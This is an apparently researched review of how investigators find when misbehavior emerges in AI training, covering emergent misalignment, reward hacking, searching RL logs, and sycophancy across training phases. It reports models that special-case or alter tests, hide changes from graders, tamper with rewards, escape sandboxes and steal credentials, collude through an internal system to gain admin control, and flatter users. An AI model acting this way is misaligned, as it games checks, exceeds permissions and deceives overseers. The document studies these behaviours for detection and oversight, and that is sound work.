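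The training data mattered too. In the same study, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6 percent of the task, and early stopping never preserved 90 percent of the skill. This is probably because the alignment test covers harm and safety, which bad medical advice directly concerns. If so, the long delay in the insecure-code runs partly reflects how different the test was from the training data, and an investigator shouldn't expect a similar delay elsewhere.

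Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a good remedy. In their runs, which lasted about 300 steps on a dataset of similar size, the coding skill began to separate from the control before step 40 but was still improving well after misalignment had begun. The two studies agree that the skill starts to develop first, but disagree about how much of it is left to learn when misalignment starts. Some of that disagreement may come from the measures, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* relied on 720 sampled completions from each model, and a log-probability measure might have found a difference earlier.

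Stopping early also works only if the model isn't trained further. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method for preventing emergent misalignment by constraining some of a model's internal features. The method worked for one pass through the training data, but the misalignment eventually returned with continued training.

### The dispute over a phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change of state, such as water freezing. Several papers have used the term for emergent misalignment, but they measured quite different things.

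Turner and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), looked at the weights. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Their smallest adapter was simple enough for them to follow the direction in which it moved. If v(t) is one of the adapter's vectors at step t, their measure was the cosine similarity between

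v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

This measure equals −1 when the vector moves in a straight line and +1 when it fully reverses, so a peak marks a sharp turn. The researchers reported such a turn around the time the model became misaligned, along with a spike in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push on the weights.

Arnold and Lörch, in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment* (2025), looked at behavior instead. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, they found that changes in alignment made up only about 3 percent of the total change in behavior during fine-tuning, and that alignment degraded last, after style and persona had changed. The moment of greatest overall change could therefore be a poor estimate of when the misalignment emerged.

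In the supplement to their paper, Betley and colleagues also call emergent misalignment a distinct kind of phase transition. Their evidence is the log-probability curves, but these rise steadily after they separate, so "phase transition" seems like a strong term. They ran the supplement's experiments mainly to distinguish the effect from grokking, in which a model memorizes its training data and only much later learns to generalize. Weight decay makes grokking more likely, but removing it did not change the curves, and further passes through the data made them level off.

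Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, checked whether a turn in the weights reliably marks the onset of misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. The model became misaligned, and its adapter turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but the turn did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in the later phases. Those phases had many smaller peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned. The gradient norm had no clear spike apart from one near step 200, which Rao and colleagues consider spurious.

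The first phase gives the strongest evidence against using the turn to date an onset. The later phases test the original claim less directly, because the adapter had already been through one round of training and may have needed to turn less. The study used only one base model and mostly one kind of data. It shows that the turn is unreliable, but it doesn't rule out an abrupt internal change that some other measure could detect.

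Rao and colleagues also found a sudden change that was partly an artifact. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to be enough to realign the model, and training it on the risky advice again had little effect. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the risky advice could misalign the model again. Length explained much of the quick recovery, but not the original onset. When a curve changes abruptly at the boundary between two datasets, it is worth checking whether the datasets also differ in length or format.

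### Misalignment from reward hacking

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers gave the model examples of bad behavior. In RL, the model has to find the behavior itself, so there are two onsets to look for, the start of the reward hacking and the start of any broader misalignment.

In one version of the experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described ways to cheat on coding tasks. One trick was to end a program with a success code before the tests could run. They then trained the model with RL in real Anthropic coding environments where these tricks worked. Models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious actors.

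The documents alone did not raise the model's misalignment score, and preventing the reward hacking worked as a remedy. These two comparisons date the misalignment more convincingly than a curve alone could. They place the onset in RL and suggest that it depended on the reward hacking, not on RL in general.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with three possible hacks in a set of programming problems. When the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them, all four models learned to use them in most runs. When information about the hacks came only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to use them and neither GPT-OSS model did.

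Broad misalignment was much less consistent. In the experiments with documents alone, the worst model scored 12.8 percent for misalignment overall, with 65 percent on the Frame Colleague test but only 2.5 percent on the questions from Betley and colleagues. The rates are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the institute replaced the original judges after finding that they sometimes counted confused or garbled answers from small models as misaligned.

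In two of the replication's four models, the synthetic documents raised the misalignment score before RL began, so at least part of the change in those models dates from the earlier phase. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly toward misalignment in a control run where cheating was impossible. An investigator who compared this model only with its own starting point would have blamed some of that drift on the hacking.

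For most runs, the replication doesn't show when misalignment began, because Golechha and colleagues published misalignment results for every checkpoint of only one run. For the others, they tested a checkpoint from just after the cheating peaked. The cheating also sometimes began more than once. In several long runs, the model learned to cheat, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and then it learned to cheat again.

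Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a more varied set of coding environments and let the models discover the hacks. Both models learned to hack often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. On one task outside the training set, where a model could take more processors than it was allowed, cheating increased steadily during training.

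Yet they found almost no broader misalignment. Scores on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests were near zero both before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed a test about disrupting monitoring at both points. Both models did become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples, so they were not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait associated with bad character, while varied RL environments teach it a collection of separate tricks. They regard this as a guess, and their training may also have been too short or too weak to produce the broader effect.

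### An onset that most tests miss

In 2026, Anthropic trained an Opus-sized model on 80 of its production environments that it knew were hackable. The model, Hacker-Opus, would do serious harm to get a high score. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its reward.

The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no way to earn reward by misbehaving. Anthropic's researchers found it very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything was wrong. A plot of only those results across training could have stayed nearly flat while a dangerous tendency developed.

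The starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorized cyberattack in the same simulations, so the tendency to do so emerged during the RL. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can't show when during the RL it emerged.

There is some evidence about which tests are likely to show an onset during fine-tuning. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt was from the average of the training data, using activations (the numbers a network computes while processing text) from the model before any bad training. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more harmful the model's answers to it tended to be after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before.

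The format of the data mattered as well as its subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misalignment on the standard questions fell by an average of 52.5 percent. Betley and colleagues saw a related effect in models trained on insecure code. Asking these models to answer general questions in a Python template made misaligned answers more common, and such answers appeared even in models that had seemed fine when asked the same questions normally.

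An investigator who suspects a particular dataset can use this correlation to decide which tests to run first, starting with prompts that resemble the data in subject and format. The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts than −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the results over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the network layer where it was strongest. They also studied only supervised fine-tuning. For a model like Hacker-Opus, the most useful prompts may be those with a visible grader and a way to cheat it, whatever the task is about.

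## What training logs and evaluation histories show

Retesting checkpoints can show when a misbehavior began only if the investigator has a test that brings it out. If the developer kept the rollouts from reinforcement learning, engineers can search them without such a test, even for behavior that nobody was watching for during training.

### What an RL log contains

A useful log has one entry for each rollout. The entry records the training step, the task, the version of its environment, the model's reasoning, its actions and their results (such as test output), and the reward. A reward often has several components, such as a point for passing the tests, a small bonus for readable code and a deduction for excessive length. The log should list them separately, because the total can hide the one that encouraged the misbehavior.

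An investigator can use these entries to find out when a behavior occurred and whether training rewarded it. Checkpoints can't show whether the behavior was rewarded. An engineer can rerun the same task on an old checkpoint, but the new attempt only shows what the model tended to do at that point in training.

Many RL methods make a response more likely if it scores above the average for attempts at the same task. The investigator can therefore compare rollouts within each task:

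Δ = (mean reward of rollouts with the behavior) − (mean reward of rollouts without it)

If Δ is positive, the behavior earned more reward on that task than honest attempts did. Suppose a model attempts a hard coding problem eight times. Two attempts special-case the tests, and both receive a reward of 1. Of the six honest attempts, only one succeeds, so their average reward is 1/6 and Δ is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. On an easier problem, where all six honest attempts succeed, Δ is zero. A loophole in the grader therefore encourages cheating mostly on problems that the model can't yet solve reliably, and this effect can fade as the model improves.

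### How engineers search the log

Searching the logs for keywords takes the least effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often labeled special cases in its code with a comment, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces reasoning in which OpenAI models wrote "Let's hack" during training. A keyword search misses anything the model phrases differently, and a model's vocabulary can change during training, as it did in the o3 checkpoints.

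A classifier, usually another language model told what to look for, can catch more. For Claude Mythos 5.1, whose system card appeared in September 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 look for rollouts in which the model tried to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. Opus 4.8 also judged whether each attempt had earned reward.

Classifier errors matter a great deal when the behavior is rare. Let p be the true rate of the behavior, s the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and f the share of innocent rollouts that it flags by mistake. The measured rate, q, is then

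q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

If 0.1 percent of rollouts contain the behavior, and a classifier flags 90 percent of those and 0.5 percent of the rest, the measured rate is about 0.59 percent, and only about 15 percent of the flagged rollouts are real cases. Anthropic designed two of its classifiers for Mythos 5.1 to flag only clear-cut cases, which keeps the false positive rate low but misses more of the behavior.

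People therefore need to read a sample of the flagged rollouts and some of the unflagged ones, and check what the model did as well as what it said it did. In a test of Claude Fable 5.2 described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice skimmed the rollouts that a grader had marked as cheating and at first took them for grader errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the code differed from those in the descriptions.

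The model's reasoning is also an incomplete record of its misbehavior. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72 percent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, so a search for stated intentions would have missed the rest. If the reward function has access to the reasoning, training can also teach a model to leave out the incriminating parts and keep cheating. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A decline in suspicious reasoning during such a run would be weak evidence that cheating had declined.

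The last stage is to divide the number of confirmed cases by the number of rollouts searched at each training step. When the behavior is rare, a single step usually contains too few cases. At a rate of 0.06 percent, an investigator needs about 17,000 rollouts to find ten cases and may have to combine many steps to get that many rollouts, which makes the rate more reliable but the date less precise.

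### Special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (February 2025) describes a fairly consistent pattern. The model tried several general solutions, ran the tests and debugged the failures. If it kept failing, it sometimes special-cased the tests or changed them to match its output. It did this mostly when it couldn't find a complete solution, when the tests contradicted each other, or when unusual inputs didn't fit a general approach.

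User testing missed the behavior because it was rare in normal use. It usually appeared only after repeated failures in an agentic coding session, in which the model edits files and runs programs itself. A tester who asked for a single function would seldom see it. RL on coding tasks produces such repeated failures much more often, and Anthropic's automated classifiers found the behavior in the training transcripts.

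The choice of transcripts mattered as much as the classifiers. Anthropic also used a similar kind of monitoring on the model's reasoning for 9,833 varied prompts. It looked for reward hacking, among other things, and found none, even though this style of monitoring had originally helped reveal the behavior. An investigator with only those results would have had no reason to suspect special-casing.

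Anthropic attributes the habit to reward hacking during RL but gives no training step, rate or curve for it. Without a rate from before RL, readers can't tell whether RL created the habit or amplified an existing one. Anthropic did test six snapshots of the model for capabilities related to catastrophic risk: an early one with minimal fine-tuning, two without safeguards, two release candidates and the final model. Running a coding test with flawed or very difficult problems on the same snapshots might have considerably narrowed down when the habit emerged.

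After finding the special-casing, Anthropic changed the training process and significantly reduced the behavior before release. Comparing an early snapshot with the released model would therefore understate how common special-casing became at its peak.

### How later Claude system cards report hacking

For Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic built new tests for reward hacking and ran them throughout training as an early warning system. It also improved its classifiers, used reviewers trained to spot hacks to check the coding environments, and did a more open-ended search for ways the model "games" a task. The published results are percentages that compare the new models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

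| Measure of hacking | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone coding problems, by classifier | 44 | 9 | 4 |
| The same problems, by hidden tests | 23 | 13 | 12 |
| Impossible tasks, ordinary prompt | 78 | 51 | 51 |
| Impossible tasks, prompt forbidding hacks | 80 | 19 | 7 |
| First training environment | 54 | 15 | 13 |
| Second training environment | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Hacking on the hack-prone problems fell by about 80 percent from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 according to the classifier, but by about 43 percent according to hidden tests. Hidden tests check whether a solution works beyond the tests the model was given, and they can overstate hacking because an honest but faulty solution also fails them.

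An overall hacking rate can mislead because rates differ between environments. Sonnet 3.7 hacked in 54 percent of rollouts in one of the two training environments and 4 percent in the other. If the first supplied 10 percent of the rollouts early in a run and 30 percent later, and the second supplied the rest, the overall rate would rise from 9 to 19 percent without any change in the model. An investigator should therefore plot each environment separately or follow a fixed set of environments throughout.

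Although Anthropic ran these tests during training, it published only one figure per model for each measure. The figures show that the improvement came between two releases, but not when it happened during training. Anthropic also corrected the rate at which Opus 4 hacked in the impossible tasks when the prompt forbade it, from 5 percent to 19 percent. If a later model had also scored 19 percent, an evaluation history that kept the old figure would have shown hacking almost quadrupling, even though the two models behaved alike.

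By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting on behavior over the course of RL. For Mythos 5.1, it sampled rollouts at every training step. It also ran the same classifiers, with the same judge, on the training of every model it had released since Opus 4.6. On a large family of agentic coding environments, Mythos 5.1's rate of rewarded cheating was about 0.06 percent, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for the earlier models, and it was roughly stable throughout the run.

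Attempts to cheat were far more common. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of those models, the classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20 to 28 percent of rollouts, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Anthropic cautions that whether such an attempt is bad often depends on context. Still, the gap suggests that most flagged attempts earned no reward, which a test of the finished model couldn't have revealed.

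Another classifier found no misuse of credentials by Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older environments, but flagged 0.43 percent of rollouts across the model's full training mix, including attempts that the model abandoned. The full mix included newer environments, which may have offered more chances to misuse credentials, so the difference doesn't establish that the model became more willing to do so during RL.

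#### Habits older than the run

Anthropic also measured how often Mythos 5.1 reasoned about being graded when the prompt hadn't mentioned a grader. Most of the long agentic coding rollouts contained such reasoning at the start of RL, and the rate stayed fairly constant afterward. The behavior must therefore have emerged before the log begins, and dating it would require earlier checkpoints or data from earlier training phases.

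Rollout length changed during the run, and longer rollouts were more likely to contain this reasoning. Anthropic plotted long and short rollouts separately so that a shift toward longer ones would not be mistaken for an increase in reasoning about graders. Each point combined data from a sixth of the run, so the curves could not date a change very precisely.

Relatively early in the run, staff reading rollouts by hand noticed that some computer-use environments, in which the model operates a desktop through its graphical interface, rewarded destructive actions. A few tasks opened on a login screen but didn't supply a password, so they rewarded guesses such as "admin123". In more extreme cases, the model created new access keys to get past the screen.

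The log shows that this run rewarded guessing credentials, but not that the habit began there. When Anthropic built a separate test with login screens, every production Claude model it tested tried to guess credentials in every rollout, including models released before Mythos 5.1. Some of the earlier models may have learned the habit from similar environments.

An audit then found that around half of the computer-use environments encouraged hacking or made it possible. Anthropic had checked them for loopholes, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the hacks, and it hadn't rechecked the older environments after improving its procedure. A loophole can therefore go unused for a long time, and the first rewarded hack in the log may reflect the model's growing skill more than a new willingness to cheat.

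Logged rollouts can also be used to test later models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) collected training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from the automated grader, then asked the model to summarize the work without asking directly about the changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2 percent of the time, about as often as Opus 5.5 and more often than the other Claude models tested. An investigator could give the same sessions to successive checkpoints to find when the model became willing to admit the changes. The original hiding would have to be dated separately, and Anthropic doesn't give a date for it in this summary.

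### OpenAI's goblins

One unusually complete example of tracing a behavior to a reward involves a much less harmful habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated the growing number of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its models' metaphors.

OpenAI began investigating in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. It checked the model's responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of them asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, and it acknowledges that the habit may have started earlier. The counts came from conversations with users, so OpenAI could use them to link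 the rise to a release but not to a training step.

A few months later, the increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI did a second analysis that broke the mentions down by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

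That still didn't show that training was the cause. The Nerdy personality used a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) that called for playful language. Such a prompt might lead a model to mention goblins even if training had never rewarded it for doing so.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward signal intended to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. A reward with no preference should do so in about half of them.

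The percentage doesn't show how large the preference was. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favored playfulness in general rather than goblins specifically. Either preference would explain the habit, because RL can reinforce incidental words along with whatever earned the reward. But if the reward favored playfulness in general, another tic could develop even after goblins were filtered out.

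The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions over training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had quadrupled from 1 to 4 percent with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.02 to 0.08 percent without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior. Another reward that applied in both conditions could produce similar curves, but the audit makes that less likely.

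In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added a prompt instruction to suppress them.

Without this history, an investigator could have mistaken changes in the traffic data for changes in the model and concluded that the habit had faded and then come back. Mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses in mid-March because OpenAI had withdrawn the Nerdy prompt, and withdrawing a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. GPT-5.5 then used the words more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

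### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

Sometimes the release dates are precise but no useful measurements accompany them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The model's behavior therefore worsened between two known versions, and users encountered the problem over a few days.

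But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so it had no series of scores showing how much the behavior had increased. The release dates also can't rule out a slower rise beforehand. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. If the company kept the earlier versions, it could still run a new sycophancy test on all of them.

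The dates also don't show which change was responsible. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones for memory, fresher data and user feedback. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users can prefer agreeable answers.

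The tests OpenAI did run mostly supported the release: offline evaluations looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judged these user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same agreeable behavior that the new reward encouraged could easily score well in them. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' comments are the only clear sign of a problem in the record from before the release.

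Even a test that stays the same from release to release can give a misleading history. In a coding environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Peralice tested Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. The cheating rate was 57 percent for Fable 5.1 and 34 percent for Fable 5.2, a drop of 23 points. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rates were 53 and 7 percent, a drop of 46 points.

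Peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Results from Anthropic's own audits suggest the same thing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test, and letting this affect a choice, in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changes the model's behavior, which someone comparing the two releases would need to know.

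### False onsets and missed ones

A classifier finds only the behavior that its instructions describe. One that looks for special-casing will miss password guessing, and Anthropic's staff first noticed the guessing by reading rollouts. Even with better instructions, classifiers often couldn't tell whether an action in such a complex environment counted as a hack. OpenAI's check for verbal tics included goblins only because one employee had noticed them. So a flat curve from a classifier can't rule out a behavior that nobody thought to describe.

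More serious behavior can also go unnoticed. According to Rogero, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software management system for over two months in 2026, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of it only when the system crashed in early July. Because the crash shows only when OpenAI discovered the behavior, dating its start would require a new search of earlier records for the first message.

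Improving a classifier during a training run can make a behavior seem to emerge when its true rate hasn't changed. Suppose the true rate stays at 2 percent, and engineers replace a classifier that catches 40 percent of cases with one that catches 90 percent. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate jumps from 0.8 to 1.8 percent on the day of the switch, and anyone using a threshold between those rates would date the onset to that day. Anthropic improved its detection of computer-use hacking while training Mythos 5.1, so a simple count of flagged rollouts from that run could easily contain such a jump.

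When the classifier changes, engineers should rescore the old rollouts and redraw the whole curve, as they would after a change of judge in checkpoint tests. They should also record each change to the classifier's instructions or underlying model, because either can alter what it flags.

A model's training log can also start too late to show where a habit began if the model was trained on another model's outputs. OpenAI used rollouts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and when it searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model trained on such data could already have the habit of mentioning these creatures when RL starts, even if no reward in its own run favored it. To date the habit, an investigator would have to trace the SFT examples to the model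 that wrote them and search that model's log.

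## Which phase: evidence from models with public checkpoints

Outsiders usually can't test a company's account of where a misbehavior came from, because the company doesn't release its checkpoints and training data. Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 are exceptions. Their developers released a checkpoint from the end of each major training phase, along with most of the training data, so anyone can compare the model before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training or reinforcement learning (RL).

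The Allen Institute for AI made Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, made SmolLM3. The public records still have gaps. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining text is not public. For the RL phases of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the institute released the tasks and rewards but not the rollouts. An investigator with only one checkpoint per phase would also miss a rise and fall within a phase, like the one in Olmo 3's instrumental reasoning.

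Much of the research on these models is about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a good test case because researchers have usually blamed one training phase for it without testing the others.

### Why preference training gets the blame

The common view is that preference training causes sycophancy. People comparing two answers tend to like the one that agrees with them, so the answers marked as better are more agreeable on average, and a model trained toward them becomes more agreeable too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for the first step from Sharma and colleagues, who found that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. The GPT-4o update also seemed to fit this view, since OpenAI thought a reward based on users' ratings had probably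 made the model more sycophantic.

The rest of the argument has less evidence to support it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on human comparisons guides RL. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy as mostly observational, and notes that researchers often can't tell whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

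Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review contrary early results in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. A year later, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found them barely sycophantic.

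### Three models and three tests

Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on the checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. SycEval presents an argument for a wrong answer to a mathematical or medical question and counts how often the model's correct answer becomes wrong. In Perez and colleagues' opinion test, a user describes their background and views and asks which of two positions the model supports. A model with no tendency to agree would score 50 percent. ELEPHANT mostly uses requests for personal advice and measures how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

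| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
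| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes largely from pretraining and SFT, and that preference training plays a minor and inconsistent part.

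The second half of that conclusion is well supported for these models. If preference training were the main cause, most of the scores should have jumped in that phase, and none did. But three of the four increases were in Olmo 3, which got worse on every test, so the effect may look "minor and inconsistent" because preference training matters in some models but not others.

The first half of the conclusion fits the table less well. Olmo 3's score on the opinion test rose from 79.6 percent after SFT to 93.5 percent in the final model. Preference training added only 2.2 points, and the last phase, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), added the other 11.7. RLVR, which neither side of the dispute had blamed, accounts for more than half of the total increase since the base model. On political questions alone, the score rose from 75 to 93 percent during RLVR. Without the rollouts,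 outsiders can't check which answers the reward favored.

Expressing the SFT score as a share of a later score also overstates how decisive SFT was, because a neutral model already scores 50 on the opinion test. Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint had 85 percent of the final model's score, but only 68 percent when both scores are measured from neutral (29.6 of 43.5 points).

Pooling scores across subjects can also hide changes. Olmo 3's SycEval score rose by 3.3 points during preference training, but this combines a rise of 6.6 points on mathematics with a fall of 4.5 points on medicine.

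### When a base model looks sycophantic

On SycEval, all three models scored highest before any post-training. The base models' scores may reflect the models being weak and the prompt being unusual, rather than strong sycophancy that came from pretraining and that SFT partly removed.

Yang and colleagues gave the base models a plain text to continue, containing the model's first answer, then the user's objection, then the label "Revised Answer:". Text after that label usually gives a different answer, so a model that only continues text may switch even if it has no tendency to please anyone. The later checkpoints received the objection as an ordinary chat message.

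A base model may also be less sure of its answers. Yao and colleagues separate this from the influence of the user's claim. Suppose a model prefers answer a, and the prompt claims that the answer is x. Let p₀ be the model's probabilities without the claim and p its probabilities with it. Then

gap₀ = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x)

push = gap₀ − [log p(a) − log p(x)]

The gap is the initial lead of the model's own answer, and the push is how much the claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

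For example, a base model might give its own answer a probability of 60 percent and the claimed answer 30 percent, a log-probability gap of 0.69. After post-training, the probabilities might be 90 and 5 percent, a gap of 2.89. If the claim influenced both models equally, reducing each gap by 1.5, only the base model would switch. So the switching rate can fall after SFT just because the model has become more confident.

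On ELEPHANT, the base models' weakness had the opposite effect. Many of their answers were repetitive or ignored the user's situation, and a judge found only 15 to 48 percent of all base-model answers usable, depending on the model and the question set. The Olmo 3 base model validated users seeking advice in 26 percent of all its answers but 47 percent of the usable ones. Excluding the unusable answers reduces the apparent effect of SFT from 57 percentage points to 37. For base models, the table above counts only usable answers, which is fairer, though these may come from easier questions.

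One of ELEPHANT's tasks was too hard for the base models, so their results on it are uninformative. The task shows the model posts from a Reddit forum whose readers judged the poster to be in the wrong, and asks for a one-word verdict. The SmolLM3 base model sided with the poster in 0.2 percent of cases and the Olmo 3 base model in 99.7 percent, because each nearly always gave the same verdict, whatever the post said.

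### Deference and capitulation

Researchers also disagree about the origin of sycophancy because they use the word for different behaviors. Yao and colleagues distinguish deference, in which a claim in the prompt sways the model before it answers, from capitulation, in which the model drops its answer because the user objects. They used multiple-choice questions to test 13 checkpoints from five model lines, including Tülu 3 and an earlier Olmo.

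Every base model deferred to claims, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. But the base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base model, even on questions where both had been equally sure.

SycEval's overall score mixes these behaviors, because half of its challenges come before the question and half come after the model's answer. A large change in capitulation could therefore look small in that score.

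Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured only capitulation. They chose 1,000 factual questions that all their models could answer, and objected to each correct answer in 11 ways. Olmo 3 7B gave in 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent after direct preference optimization (DPO), and the rate stayed about the same through RL. In Tülu 3, the rate fell slightly during DPO. SycEval results moved in the same direction as these for each model, so the two studies' results differ mainly in how much DPO changed Olmo 3.

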